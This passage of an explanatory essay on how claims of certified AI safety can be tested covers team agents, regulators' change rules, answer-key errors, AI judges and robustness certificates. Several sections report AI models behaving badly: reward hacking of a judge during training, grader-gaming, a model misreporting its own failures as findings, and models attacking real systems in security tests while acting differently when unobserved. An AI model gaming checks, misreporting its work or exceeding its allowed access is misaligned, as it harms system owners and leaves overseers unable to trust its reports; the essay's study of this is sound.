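In another task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator who knew how a single agent behaved and how a team behaved on one task could not have predicted how a team would behave on the other.

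On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average across the models. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer kept to its own part of the program, so teams were less likely to run the whole program on real data, discover that it was missing patients and try to fix it. When the researchers compared runs that were alike in these three respects, the gap shrank to about four points and was no longer statistically significant. The explanation worked less well for the recommender.

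Several obvious remedies did not reliably help, including a group chat and having agents review one another's work, even when the agents were told to look for safety problems. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system, and one programmer became responsible for safety, with authority to change any file.

The study covers only Claude models, and both programming tasks set goals that no program could meet together. Teams might do better when safety and cost don't conflict. But the results still show that a certificate for one agent shouldn't cover a team. If the retailer divides its refund work among three agents, the one that examines photographs may notice that a claim looks false and leave the matter to the others. The retailer would have to test all three together.

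### When a successor succeeds every time

A model can differ so much from its predecessor that detecting the change doesn't take thousands of cases. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, December 2026) describes tests on the institute's hardest simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised the network, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in every completed run, without human help. The institute had not deliberately planted any way in, so the models had to find their own.

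In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the model hacked a test network in all 12 of its runs. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in 12 runs put the model's success rate above 78% with 95% confidence. However, the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a real company.

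Progress was less even on other tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest level, "Elite". GPT-5.6 Sol had scored about the same on easy, medium and hard challenges, so its scores were of little use for predicting where its successor would improve most.

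The institute's result also matters to people who don't use these models. Stronger models overturned any conclusion from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures that the test network was safe from AI attackers, even though the network had not changed. Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wanted organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

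The refund agent is vulnerable in the same way. A fraudster with a better model can write more convincing claims and fake better photographs of broken kettles, so the retailer needs to repeat its tests regularly as well as after each update.

### Two rules for approving changes

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to comply with parts of the AI Act. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to what the European Commission describes as a small number of providers of the most advanced models. These providers must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. They must update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case that the risks are acceptable.

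The code's examples of such grounds include further training, new tools, more computing power per answer, a material change in how people use the model, a serious incident or near miss, and evidence that the original tests were misleading. If the developer deliberately changes a model already on the market, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Developers must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

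A model can avoid parts of this process if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For each type of risk, the developer must meet three conditions:

- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, within a "negligible" margin of error.
- It knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has increased.

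A model that qualifies for a risk does not need outside evaluators for that risk, and if it qualifies for every risk, it is also exempt from the six-monthly update. The reference model must have completed the full assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared. The full-assessment requirement should prevent long chains of models that are each slightly worse than the last, but the exception for older models allows some reference models that nobody has assessed under the code.

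The benchmark condition resembles a non-inferiority test with no specified margin. The code tells developers to leave a wide safety margin for measurement error but doesn't say how wide. The benchmarks also measure capabilities, whereas the GPT-4o update changed the model's tendencies. The code covers tendencies mainly through the last condition, which depends on what the developer knows or has reason to suspect. Before that update launched, OpenAI had only its testers' sense that something was slightly off.

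The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a different rule for medical devices. Since a 2022 change in the law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell a device. In its guidance for AI devices, the FDA asks the manufacturer to describe the changes it intends to make, the tests and pass marks for each, and the likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without returning for approval.

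Under this rule, passing tests that the regulator accepted in advance is sufficient evidence for a change. For a change that the plan doesn't cover, the ordinary rules require a new submission from the manufacturer if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In the EU, by contrast, the developer decides whether a change is material and whether two models are similar enough, though it has to justify the comparison to the AI Office.

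The FDA's approach is better at preventing a developer from choosing a convenient margin after seeing the results. It suits devices with a narrow purpose, such as software that detects tumours in scans, because the manufacturer can predict most of the changes and knows what counts as an error. Both are harder for the developer of a general-purpose model. A plan for GPT-4o in early 2025 might well have omitted sycophancy, as OpenAI's own launch tests did, and the update would then have passed.

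The retailer could use a plan like the FDA's for routine changes. The plan might allow weekly edits to the agent's instructions if each new version passes the comparison with the originally certified version on 50,000 shared requests, with a margin of 0.05 points. It would not cover letting an agent that only recommends refunds pay them, switching to a successor model, or adding a second agent. Each of those changes would require a new certificate. The retailer should also adopt the EU's rule that a serious incident triggers a new assessment.

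## Is there a correct answer for every decision, and what does it cost to find?

The retailer can check a refund before paying it, or compare an updated agent with the old one, only if somebody can say which decisions are right. Software testers have the same difficulty with ordinary programs. An "oracle" is their term for whatever decides whether a program's output is correct, and the "oracle problem" is the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys the ways of getting an oracle. Specifications and models can automate part of the work, but Barr and colleagues note that when these fall short, a human makes the final judgement.

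For some programs, people cannot judge whether the output is correct, or they take too long for their judgments to be useful. Testers often call these programs "untestable", according to *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022). The paper considers autonomous systems a critical case because deciding whether they have behaved as required can be extremely difficult.

A single refund claim can raise questions with very different sources of ground truth:

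| Source of the verdict | Question about a refund | When the retailer learns the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical check | Is the refund larger than the payment? | At once |
| Expert judgement | Does the photograph show damage by the courier or by the customer? | After a few minutes of an experienced person's time |
| Later outcome | Did the customer send the kettle back, as promised? | Weeks later |
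| Contested standard | Does a dented lid make a kettle "broken"? | When somebody chooses a rule |

Testers can sometimes find errors without knowing the right answer. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, describes one method that compares two related runs of a program. The retailer could submit the same claim under two different names, and if the verdicts differ, at least one is wrong. But two matching verdicts may both be wrong, so the method doesn't supply the correct verdicts needed to bound the harm rate.

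### Checks and answer keys that were wrong

Mechanical checks take the least effort to produce a verdict, but somebody has to write them, and they contain mistakes too. *TinyMonOS* (2026) describes an operating system written entirely by AI. Twelve of the project's defects were in the checks rather than the product. One test stored numbers in an array and read them back. A multiplication bug gave the wrong position for each number, but the test kept passing because it used the same wrong position for storing and reading. Another test never ran because it had no expected result to compare with. Some commands printed a success message even though an earlier step had failed.

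No automatic check caught these faults. The AI agent found them by reading the output, which showed, for example, a success message right after an error message. *TinyMonOS* calls a false pass the most dangerous output a check can produce, because the agent trusts it.

Bugs in the test environment can raise or lower an agent's score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns that these bugs sometimes let agents cheat and sometimes stop them from finishing a task, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

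Answer keys also contain errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong.

For very hard questions the share can be much larger. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred difficult mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed. After that expert review, Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, had a random subsample reviewed again and found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the version released on 12 June, for which Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and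 removed another 12, 42% in total. The three reviews may not have counted the same things as errors.

Errors in an answer key usually make a model look weaker than it is. If a third of the answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem will score about 67%, and an official who takes that score as a limit on the model's abilities will underestimate the model. The effect grows as models improve. If a model gets 2% of questions wrong, the key is wrong on 5%, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, about 72% of the model's apparent failures are errors in the key.

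Other benchmarks have needed similar attention. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many fields, have issued a refined set of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis now includes this set in the index described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In October 2026 Epoch published reviews of eight benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch verified one, judged three flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four.

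### Experts who mark the work by hand

Much professional work has no answer key, so somebody competent has to review it. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report the results of giving six AI models 11 tasks from the work of Epoch's own staff, such as designing graphics and planning research. Each model had about as much context as a new employee and one attempt at each task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. Hong et al. count this as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it.

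Marking of this kind can catch faults that would not show up in a simple score. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was studying could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A marker had to understand the experiment to see that the limit had caused them.

Epoch graded newer models by hand in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in the hand grading, 17 points below Fable 5.2. An official who saw only the index would have thought the two models were about equally good at this work.

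Careful marking is slow, so the samples are small. If a model had met the standard on all 11 of October's tasks, and those tasks were a random sample of Epoch's work, it could still fail to meet it on up to 24% of that work. The marks also reflect Epoch's standard, and another employer might accept a chart that Epoch would reject.

The expense of grading affects which tasks get tested. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade. According to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, one benchmark of freelance work uses only projects whose output a person can judge by eye, so it leans towards multimedia work. The retailer would make the same mistake if it dropped every claim its staff found hard to decide. It would have clear verdicts on the remaining claims, but its bound wouldn't cover the claims the agent is most likely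 to get wrong.

### Verdicts that arrive late

A radiologist who sees nothing suspicious on a breast X-ray can't be sure that day that the woman doesn't have cancer. A missed cancer may come to light only when she notices a lump some months before her next screening, which doctors call an interval cancer. A Swedish randomised trial of AI-supported screening, with about 106,000 women, couldn't count the cancers the screening had missed until these interval cancers appeared.

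Gommers and colleagues published the results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, against 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Both percentages count interval cancers as misses, so nobody could have calculated them on the day of the screening. Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, even in a trial of this size.

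Waiting doesn't reveal the correct answer in every case. Screening also finds some cancers that would never have harmed the woman, and because doctors generally treat them, nobody learns which ones they were.

A long wait is a particular problem for AI models because developers replace them so often. If a company updates its model every few months but reliable verdicts take two years, it could finish certifying a model after people have stopped using it.

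Late verdicts can also reveal one kind of error more often than another. When the refund agent refuses an honest claim, some customers complain, but a customer who has been paid for an undamaged kettle has no reason to. If the retailer relied on complaints for its ground truth, it would hear about some wrongful refusals and almost no wrongful payments, so an agent that paid every claim would look nearly perfect.

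### Questions without a single answer

The retailer could investigate a dented kettle for years without learning whether it counts as broken. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) notes that much of the software testing literature assumes one true oracle for each system, and calls this unreasonable because engineers and users may have different oracles. It still assumes agreement to define its terms, which is understandable because most of the mathematics of testing needs that assumption.

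Vague instructions create the same problem. Epoch AI (2025) found that success on OSWorld, a test of how well AI models use a computer, often depends on how a model interprets ambiguous instructions. A model fails if it chooses a sensible interpretation other than the one the test scores as correct.

GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, shows how often experts disagree. Experts in various occupations compare pieces of work by AI and by professionals and say which is better. Two experts agree 71% of the time, according to *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*. Justified Posteriors, an economics podcast, concludes that taste plays a large part and that many comparisons have no objective winner.

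A little arithmetic shows how much disagreement 71% represents. Suppose every comparison did have a right answer, and each expert found it with probability q, independently of the other. The two would agree when both were right or both were wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71,

which gives a q of about 0.82. Each expert would then be wrong 18% of the time. If the experts are better than that, some of the comparisons can't have had a single right answer. Either way, one expert's verdict on work like this is a poor basis for certifying a small error rate.

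People also disagree about safety. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* mentions that red-teaming often involves subjective ratings of how risky a model is. Suppose 30% of people would call a certain chatbot answer harmful, such as an explanation of how to pick a lock, and a developer asks five people chosen at random. The answer will be labeled harmful 83% of the time if one objection is enough, but only 16% of the time if the label requires a majority. A developer could reasonably defend either rule.

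A certificate for contested decisions therefore has to include the scoring rule as well as the bound, and the developer has to choose the rule before collecting the labels. The retailer can do this fairly easily by writing into its policy that a dent counts as damage only if the lid no longer closes. Some customers will think the rule unfair, but the staff can apply it consistently. A developer of a chatbot used in many countries has a much harder choice, and no rule will make its users agree.

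### How wrong labels limit a certificate

The retailer's bound of 0.1% depends on all 3,000 of the staff's verdicts being correct. If 2% of them, about 60, were wrong, the agent made the wrong decision in those cases too, because it agreed with every verdict, and the test recorded its errors as successes.

In general, an agent that either pays or refuses can be wrong in only two ways. It can disagree with a correct label or agree with a wrong one. So

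harm rate ≤ disagreement rate + label error rate.

The clean result limits the first term to 0.1%, but the second is 2%. The official can therefore certify only that the harm rate is at most about 2.1%, or 2,100 wrong decisions a day. More cases of the same quality would reduce the first term but not the second.

This is the worst case, in which the agent makes the same mistakes as the staff. It is also the most likely explanation of a perfect score against labels like these. If the staff's errors were unrelated to the agent's decisions, even a flawless agent would appear to fail about 60 times in 3,000, so a perfect score would be practically impossible. An agent trained on the staff's past decisions could easily have learned their mistakes.

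If the errors really are unrelated, the retailer can try to correct for them. With a label error rate e and a true harm rate p, the agent will disagree with the labels at a rate of

e + p(1 − 2e).

For e = 2%, an agent with no errors should disagree with the staff about 60 times in 3,000, and one with a harm rate of 0.1% about 63 times. Chance alone moves these counts by about eight in either direction, so the retailer can't tell the two agents apart with this test. It could with a much larger test, but only if it knew e precisely. If it assumed e was 2% and the true value was 2.1%, a flawless agent would look like one with a harm rate of 0.1%. To measure e to within 0.05 percentage points, the retailer would need about 300,000 cases with perfect verdicts, and if it had those, it could test the agent on them directly.

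Using more reviewers for each case works better. If three people are each wrong 2% of the time and the majority decides, the label is wrong about 0.12% of the time. The third person has to look only when the first two disagree, so the average case needs little more than two reviews. But this error rate again holds only if the reviewers' errors are independent. If one claim in 200 includes a fake photograph good enough to fool everybody, adding reviewers can't bring the error rate below 0.5%.

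The retailer can look for such blind spots by planting false claims among the real ones. If one real claim in 20 is false, reviewers who miss 2% of the false ones will approve wrong payments on only 0.1% of all claims. If reviewers caught all of 150 planted claims, the rule of three would support a miss rate of at most 2%, provided the planted claims resemble those of real fraudsters. Software testers seem to run this kind of check less often than they should. Mughal and Bilal found that researchers most often judge an oracle by how closely it resembles a known one, not by whether it catches planted faults.

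### The cost of judging every decision

If an experienced employee needs five minutes to find the right answer to a refund claim, the original test of 3,000 cases took 250 hours, or about 31 working days for one person. Judging all 100,000 decisions the agent makes in a day would take about 8,300 hours. The retailer would need about 1,040 people working eight hours every day, which is enough to decide the claims without the agent.

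If an hour of a reviewer's time costs €25, the reviews cost about €208,000 a day, or a little over €2 each. The 100 wrong decisions a day allowed under the 0.1% limit cost only €2,000, so the retailer would spend about a hundred times what it could save. At that harm rate, reviewing everything pays only if a wrong decision costs more than about €2,100. It would therefore be worthwhile for insulin doses, where a mistake costs far more than that, but not for kettles.

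Spending the money wouldn't guarantee useful results, because harmful decisions are so rare. Suppose only ten of the 100,000 are harmful, and the reviewers catch all ten but wrongly flag 1% of the rest. They will flag about 1,000 harmless decisions, so about 99% of the flags will be false. If the retailer counted every flag as an error, it would estimate the harm rate at just over 1%, about a hundred times the true rate. For even half of the flags to be right, the reviewers could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless decision in 10,000.

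About ten more people could recheck the 1,010 flagged decisions to filter out false flags. If they made errors at the same rate as the first reviewers, and independently of them, roughly ten false flags would remain beside the ten true ones. In practice, more would probably remain, because a claim that looks suspicious to one reviewer will often look suspicious to the next. Reviewers who have seen a hundred false flags for every true one may also start dismissing every flag, including the true ones.

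Anthropic uses automated monitors to look for faults in the environments where it trains its models, such as tasks that a model can complete by cheating, and people then decide whether each flag is right. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the spring, cheating and faulty set-ups were appearing faster than the company could filter or fix them. Human reviewers dismissed some flagged environments as false positives, and flawed ones stayed in training longer than they should have. Real faults were fairly common, so these reviewers had a much easier job than reviewers looking for ten bad decisions in 100,000 would have. During a freeze of roughly a month, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its main training mix and reinstated them only after fixing them.

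### Handing the work to an AI judge

At a cent per verdict, an AI judge could review all the retailer's decisions for €1,000 a day instead of €208,000. Developers already use such judges widely, and even simple ones can be fairly accurate. RAND tested AI graders on several data sets, including HarmBench, and found that giving the grader a single rubric reduced errors more than elaborate pipelines did. In several cases, this method was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders.

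The comparison with experts is less favourable. On GDPval, an AI grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, not far below the 71% rate at which the experts agreed with one another. If there were always a right answer and the errors were independent, these figures would mean that the AI grader was right about 75% of the time and the experts about 82%. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that GDPval's creators "do not consider it a full substitute for industry expert graders."

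An AI judge also needs some basis for its verdicts. Mughal and Bilal separate the source of a verdict's authority from the mechanism that produces it, and they class the AI judge as a mechanism. A judge given the refund policy and the courier's delivery record can apply them to a claim, and the retailer can cite both to defend the verdict. If somebody only asks the judge whether the refund was right, the verdict's only authority is what the model learned in training. Just over half of the studies in their review used oracles that reach a verdict without any specification. These oracles can be used where nobody has written a specification, but they leave little to cite when somebody challenges a verdict.

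Cheap judges don't help much if they make the same mistakes as the agent. If the agent makes 100 wrong decisions a day and the judge catches 90% of them, ten remain. But if half of the wrong decisions come from a trick that fools both models, the judge misses all 50 of those and, at the same 90% rate, five of the other 50, so 55 remain. Running the same model several times and taking a vote won't fix this. Mughal and Bilal consider agreement among several programs written by one model weaker evidence than agreement with an independently developed program.

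AI judges may also overrate work like their own. GDPval's AI grader, which was based on GPT-5, agreed less with human experts when it marked work by capable OpenAI models. Hong found in November that models rated their own output above better work by people. A retailer that uses one model as both agent and judge should expect inflated scores. A judge from another company would probably be better, although models trained on similar text may still make some of the same mistakes.

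A model trained on a judge's verdicts can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In February 2026 Anthropic saw signs of this while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, similarly complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. This is one commentator's impression, but it is what one would expect from a model trained against an imperfect judge.

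An AI judge is probably best used to choose which decisions people review. If it flags 1,000 of the 100,000 decisions, ten or eleven employees can review all the flagged ones in a day. The retailer then knows how many harmful decisions the judge caught, but not how many it missed among the other 99,000. To show that it misses fewer than ten a day, people would have to review about 30,000 randomly chosen decisions that the judge had passed and find none harmful. That takes 2,500 hours, which is practical for an occasional test, but the retailer would have to repeat it whenever the judge, the agent or the fraudsters' tactics changed.

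### A search through 481 million transcripts

In July 2026 Anthropic had to find out whether its models had attacked real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. It used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model might have had internet access, and on 30 July it disclosed three incidents. In August, while assembling material for METR, Anthropic found a batch of transcripts that the search had missed, from tests that also turned out to have internet access. The batch contained a fourth incident.

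The mistake was in choosing which transcripts to examine, so judging the examined ones better would not have helped. Anthropic also wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and the number of transcripts made a slower search unattractive.

The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, picked out 9.2 million of them, just under 2%, and Claude reviewed those. People could not have done this review, because at five minutes per transcript it would take about 767,000 hours, more than 400 years of work for one person. Five minutes is optimistic, since the runs in the four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

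The wider search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is evidence that the method works, but four incidents is a tiny sample. Even if they were a fair test, finding all four would only let us say with 95% confidence that the method catches at least 47% of such incidents. They weren't quite a fair test, because Anthropic already knew about them.

Sampling could not rule out harmful transcripts among the 472 million discarded. If 3,000 random ones turned out to be harmless, up to 472,000 harmful ones might remain. Showing that there were fewer than ten would require reading more than 140 million. Confidence in the search therefore has to come mostly from the logic of the first scan, which is fairly strong because a model that attacks a system over the internet will nearly always leave an address in the transcript. Anthropic sensibly used a mechanical check where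 one was available and the AI judge for the rest.

Anthropic changed its interpretation of the incidents even though it had the right transcripts. On 30 July it described them as closer to operational failures and wrote that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. On 31 August it said its preliminary investigation suggested two alignment failures, motivated reasoning and recklessness, though it also blamed the test setup. It had not yet decided whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real.

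By 9 September, Anthropic had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards seeing a simulation despite considerable evidence against one. It conceded that its July account had relied too heavily on the model's statements about its beliefs. A model's stated reasoning could mislead an automated monitor in the same way.

Anthropic reached the later interpretation by looking for evidence beyond the model's own account. It showed fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 individual outputs the model had received during its attack, without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely than the original to recognise that the system was real. When researchers questioned the model about possible harm, it admitted more when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Tools that read its internal activity gave weak evidence that some of its statements were more confident than its internal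 state, or inconsistent with it.

The fourth incident has had less scrutiny, and the model's stated reasoning still counts as evidence there. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the model treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning, and raised the possibility that they belonged to somebody else in only 1%. Anthropic is less worried about this case than about the others, but mainly because the model repeatedly tried to abandon the task rather than because of its reasoning.

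Logs can usually show whether a model entered somebody else's system. Anthropic needed about six weeks and several kinds of experiment to decide whether the model had good reason to think it was allowed to in three such incidents, and then engaged METR to investigate independently. No company could do that for 100,000 decisions a day. A certificate that covers a model's motives as well as its actions will therefore rest on very few carefully studied cases.

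## How to assess a claim of certified or guaranteed safety

People who read that an AI system is "certified" or "guaranteed" safe usually see only the conclusion. They can work out what it is worth by asking eight questions, in this order:

1. What property does the claim cover? It could be every decision, an average rate, one component or the way a company keeps its records.
2. Over which inputs does it hold? A developer might answer "requests like last month's" or "any image within a stated distance of this one".
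3. Which specification and assumptions does it depend on? A system can meet its written rules without being what the reader would call safe.
4. At what confidence? Any bound that comes from a sample needs a confidence level.
5. Who decided which outputs were right, and how often do they make mistakes?
6. Which version does it cover, with which tools and permissions?
7. What would make it void?
8. Who checked it, what could they see, and who paid them?

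Asking the questions in this order saves work. Someone who wants to know whether the refund agent pays false claims can stop as soon as they learn that its certificate covers record-keeping. If a developer leaves a question unanswered, readers should assume the least reassuring answer that fits the wording of the safety claim.

The retailer's 3,000 clean cases support a claim that answers all eight:

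> Version 4 of our agent can pay refunds of up to €200. With 95% confidence, it makes a harmful decision on at most 0.1% of requests like those we sampled in September, provided our staff judged its decisions on that sample correctly. This claim no longer applies if we change the agent or if customers start sending different kinds of request. Our own staff ran the test, and nobody outside the company has checked it.

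The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), a US nonprofit that works on digital rights, similarly recommends that assessors disclose their methods, the assumptions that shaped their work and the version they examined. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and proposes that audit findings lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

### Certified robustness of image classifiers

An image classifier can give a picture a different label after changes too small for people to notice. A robustness certificate guarantees that no change below a certain size will alter the label of a particular picture. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to issue such certificates for large networks.

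Suppose the retailer uses a classifier to label photographs of kettles "intact" or "broken". Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of one photograph, has the classifier label each copy, and takes the most common label as the answer. A small change to the original photograph barely changes the range of noisy copies it produces, so it can't change the vote by much. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet imply security, gives the radius within which the answer can't change as

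r = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a lower limit on how often the winning label comes up, and p₂ is an upper limit for the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve.

If σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies "intact", the retailer can be 99.9% confident that p₁ is at least 0.989 and p₂ at most 0.011. The corresponding values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.29 and −2.29, so r is about 1.15.

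The method measures the distance between two pictures by squaring the change in every colour value (on a scale from 0 to 1), adding up the squares and taking the square root. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. A radius of 1.15 covers changing all of them by about 0.003, which is less than one step between the 256 brightness levels that ordinary image files use. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a distance of 1.73, so it falls outside the radius.

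The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) acknowledges this limitation for its own version of the method. If the retailer certifies the smoothed classifier but runs the original because it is faster, the system in use has no certificate.

*LipNeXt* (2026) criticizes the method's confidence level and the amount of computation it requires. Existing versions typically keep the rate of false certificates below 0.1%, which the paper describes as too high for security-critical uses. At that rate, a retailer that certified 100,000 photographs a day could issue up to 100 false certificates daily. With 100,000 noisy copies of each photograph, it would also have to run the classifier ten billion times a day.

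The certificate guarantees that the classifier's label stays the same, but the correct label may change. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered what people saw in pictures using changes small enough for the certificates to cover. The classifiers kept the old labels, as guaranteed, and were wrong. More noise or more copies wouldn't solve this problem.

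This must happen if the permitted change is large enough. In the extreme case where every pixel may change by half the range from black to white, any black-and-white picture can become the same uniform grey. Certificates for a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 8 would then require the classifier to label the same grey square as both a 3 and an 8.

Small changes can matter too, as in the kettle example. A hairline crack 100 pixels long that darkens each colour value by 0.05 moves the picture only 0.87 from the undamaged one. A certificate with a radius of 1.15 therefore guarantees that the classifier will call the cracked kettle intact. The classifier could also have been wrong about the original photograph, since the method certifies labels whether or not they are correct.

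*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still calls smoothing the state of the art in robustness certification, because it works on large networks of any design. But smoothing was built for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, while language models write free text.

*LipNeXt* scales a different method to billion-parameter models. This method limits how fast a network's scores can change as the picture changes. If the top label leads the runner-up by 0.6, and the lead can't shrink by more than 1 per unit of distance, the label can't change within a distance of 0.6. The method doesn't rely on sampling, so it avoids the 0.1% of false certificates. It still can't prevent failures like the cracked kettle, where the specification is at fault.

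### Verified software that still failed

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that keep several computers working together reliably. The systems' developers had proved important parts of them correct, but the researchers still found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results.

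Researchers found no bugs in the protocols that the developers had verified. Most of the bugs they did find were in the ordinary code that connected the verified parts to the network and the operating system, and the rest were in the specifications and the verification tools. The proofs worked where they applied, but they relied on assumptions that the developers had gotten wrong.

A more recent case involves libcrux, a library of formally verified cryptographic code. In November 2025 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda found that it produced different keys and signatures on different machines. This happened because, on processors that lack a particular instruction, libcrux used a faulty substitute that the proofs had assumed was correct.

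A retailer might prove that its payment software never requests more than €200 for a refund. But if the connection to the bank times out, the software may send the request again, and the bank may pay twice. The customer then gets €400, although the proof is still valid. A buyer of verified software should therefore ask for a list of everything the proof assumes and test those assumptions hardest. Such a list is even more necessary for guaranteed safe AI, because its assumptions include a model of the outside world.

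### Process certificates and conformity marks

ISO/IEC 42001 certificates apply to organisations. To earn one, a company has to set an AI policy, assign responsibility for it, assess the risks, keep records, audit itself and correct problems. An outside certification body then checks that it does these things. The standard doesn't set a maximum harm rate.

The certificate is still useful evidence on some of the eight questions. A company with good records can show which version it tested and who labelled the cases. Readers should check the certificate's stated scope, though, because it may cover only some of a company's offices or products.

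The EU's AI Act uses the CE mark, which already appears on toys and electrical goods. Once the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems take effect, providers will have to carry out a conformity assessment and attach the mark before selling these systems. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and judging people's creditworthiness. The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that sets insulin doses probably would be, because it would be a medical device.

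The assessment covers risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider can do the assessment itself. Outside bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices.

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number, but providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. A buyer who wants to know about the system's decisions will therefore learn more from the instructions than from the mark.

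*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) recommends that outside assessors examine both a system's outcomes and the process that produced them. Examining both is better than relying on either alone.

Outcome audits can also be ineffective if their scope is too narrow. In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

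### Rewriting "no harmful output in 520 prompts"

Suppose a developer reports that its chatbot produced no harmful output in a test of 520 prompts. Kaur proposes a 22-field template for reporting such results, which the developer would fill in separately for each model and kind of harm. The table shows the main fields, grouped and filled in for an imaginary test.

| What the template asks for | Entry for this test |
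|---|---|
| Kind of harm, and who might cause it | Help with writing malware, for someone without special skills |
| How testers tried to provoke it | A fixed list of prompts |
| Unit of counting | One prompt, with one answer to each |
| Prompts and harmful outputs | 520 and 0 |
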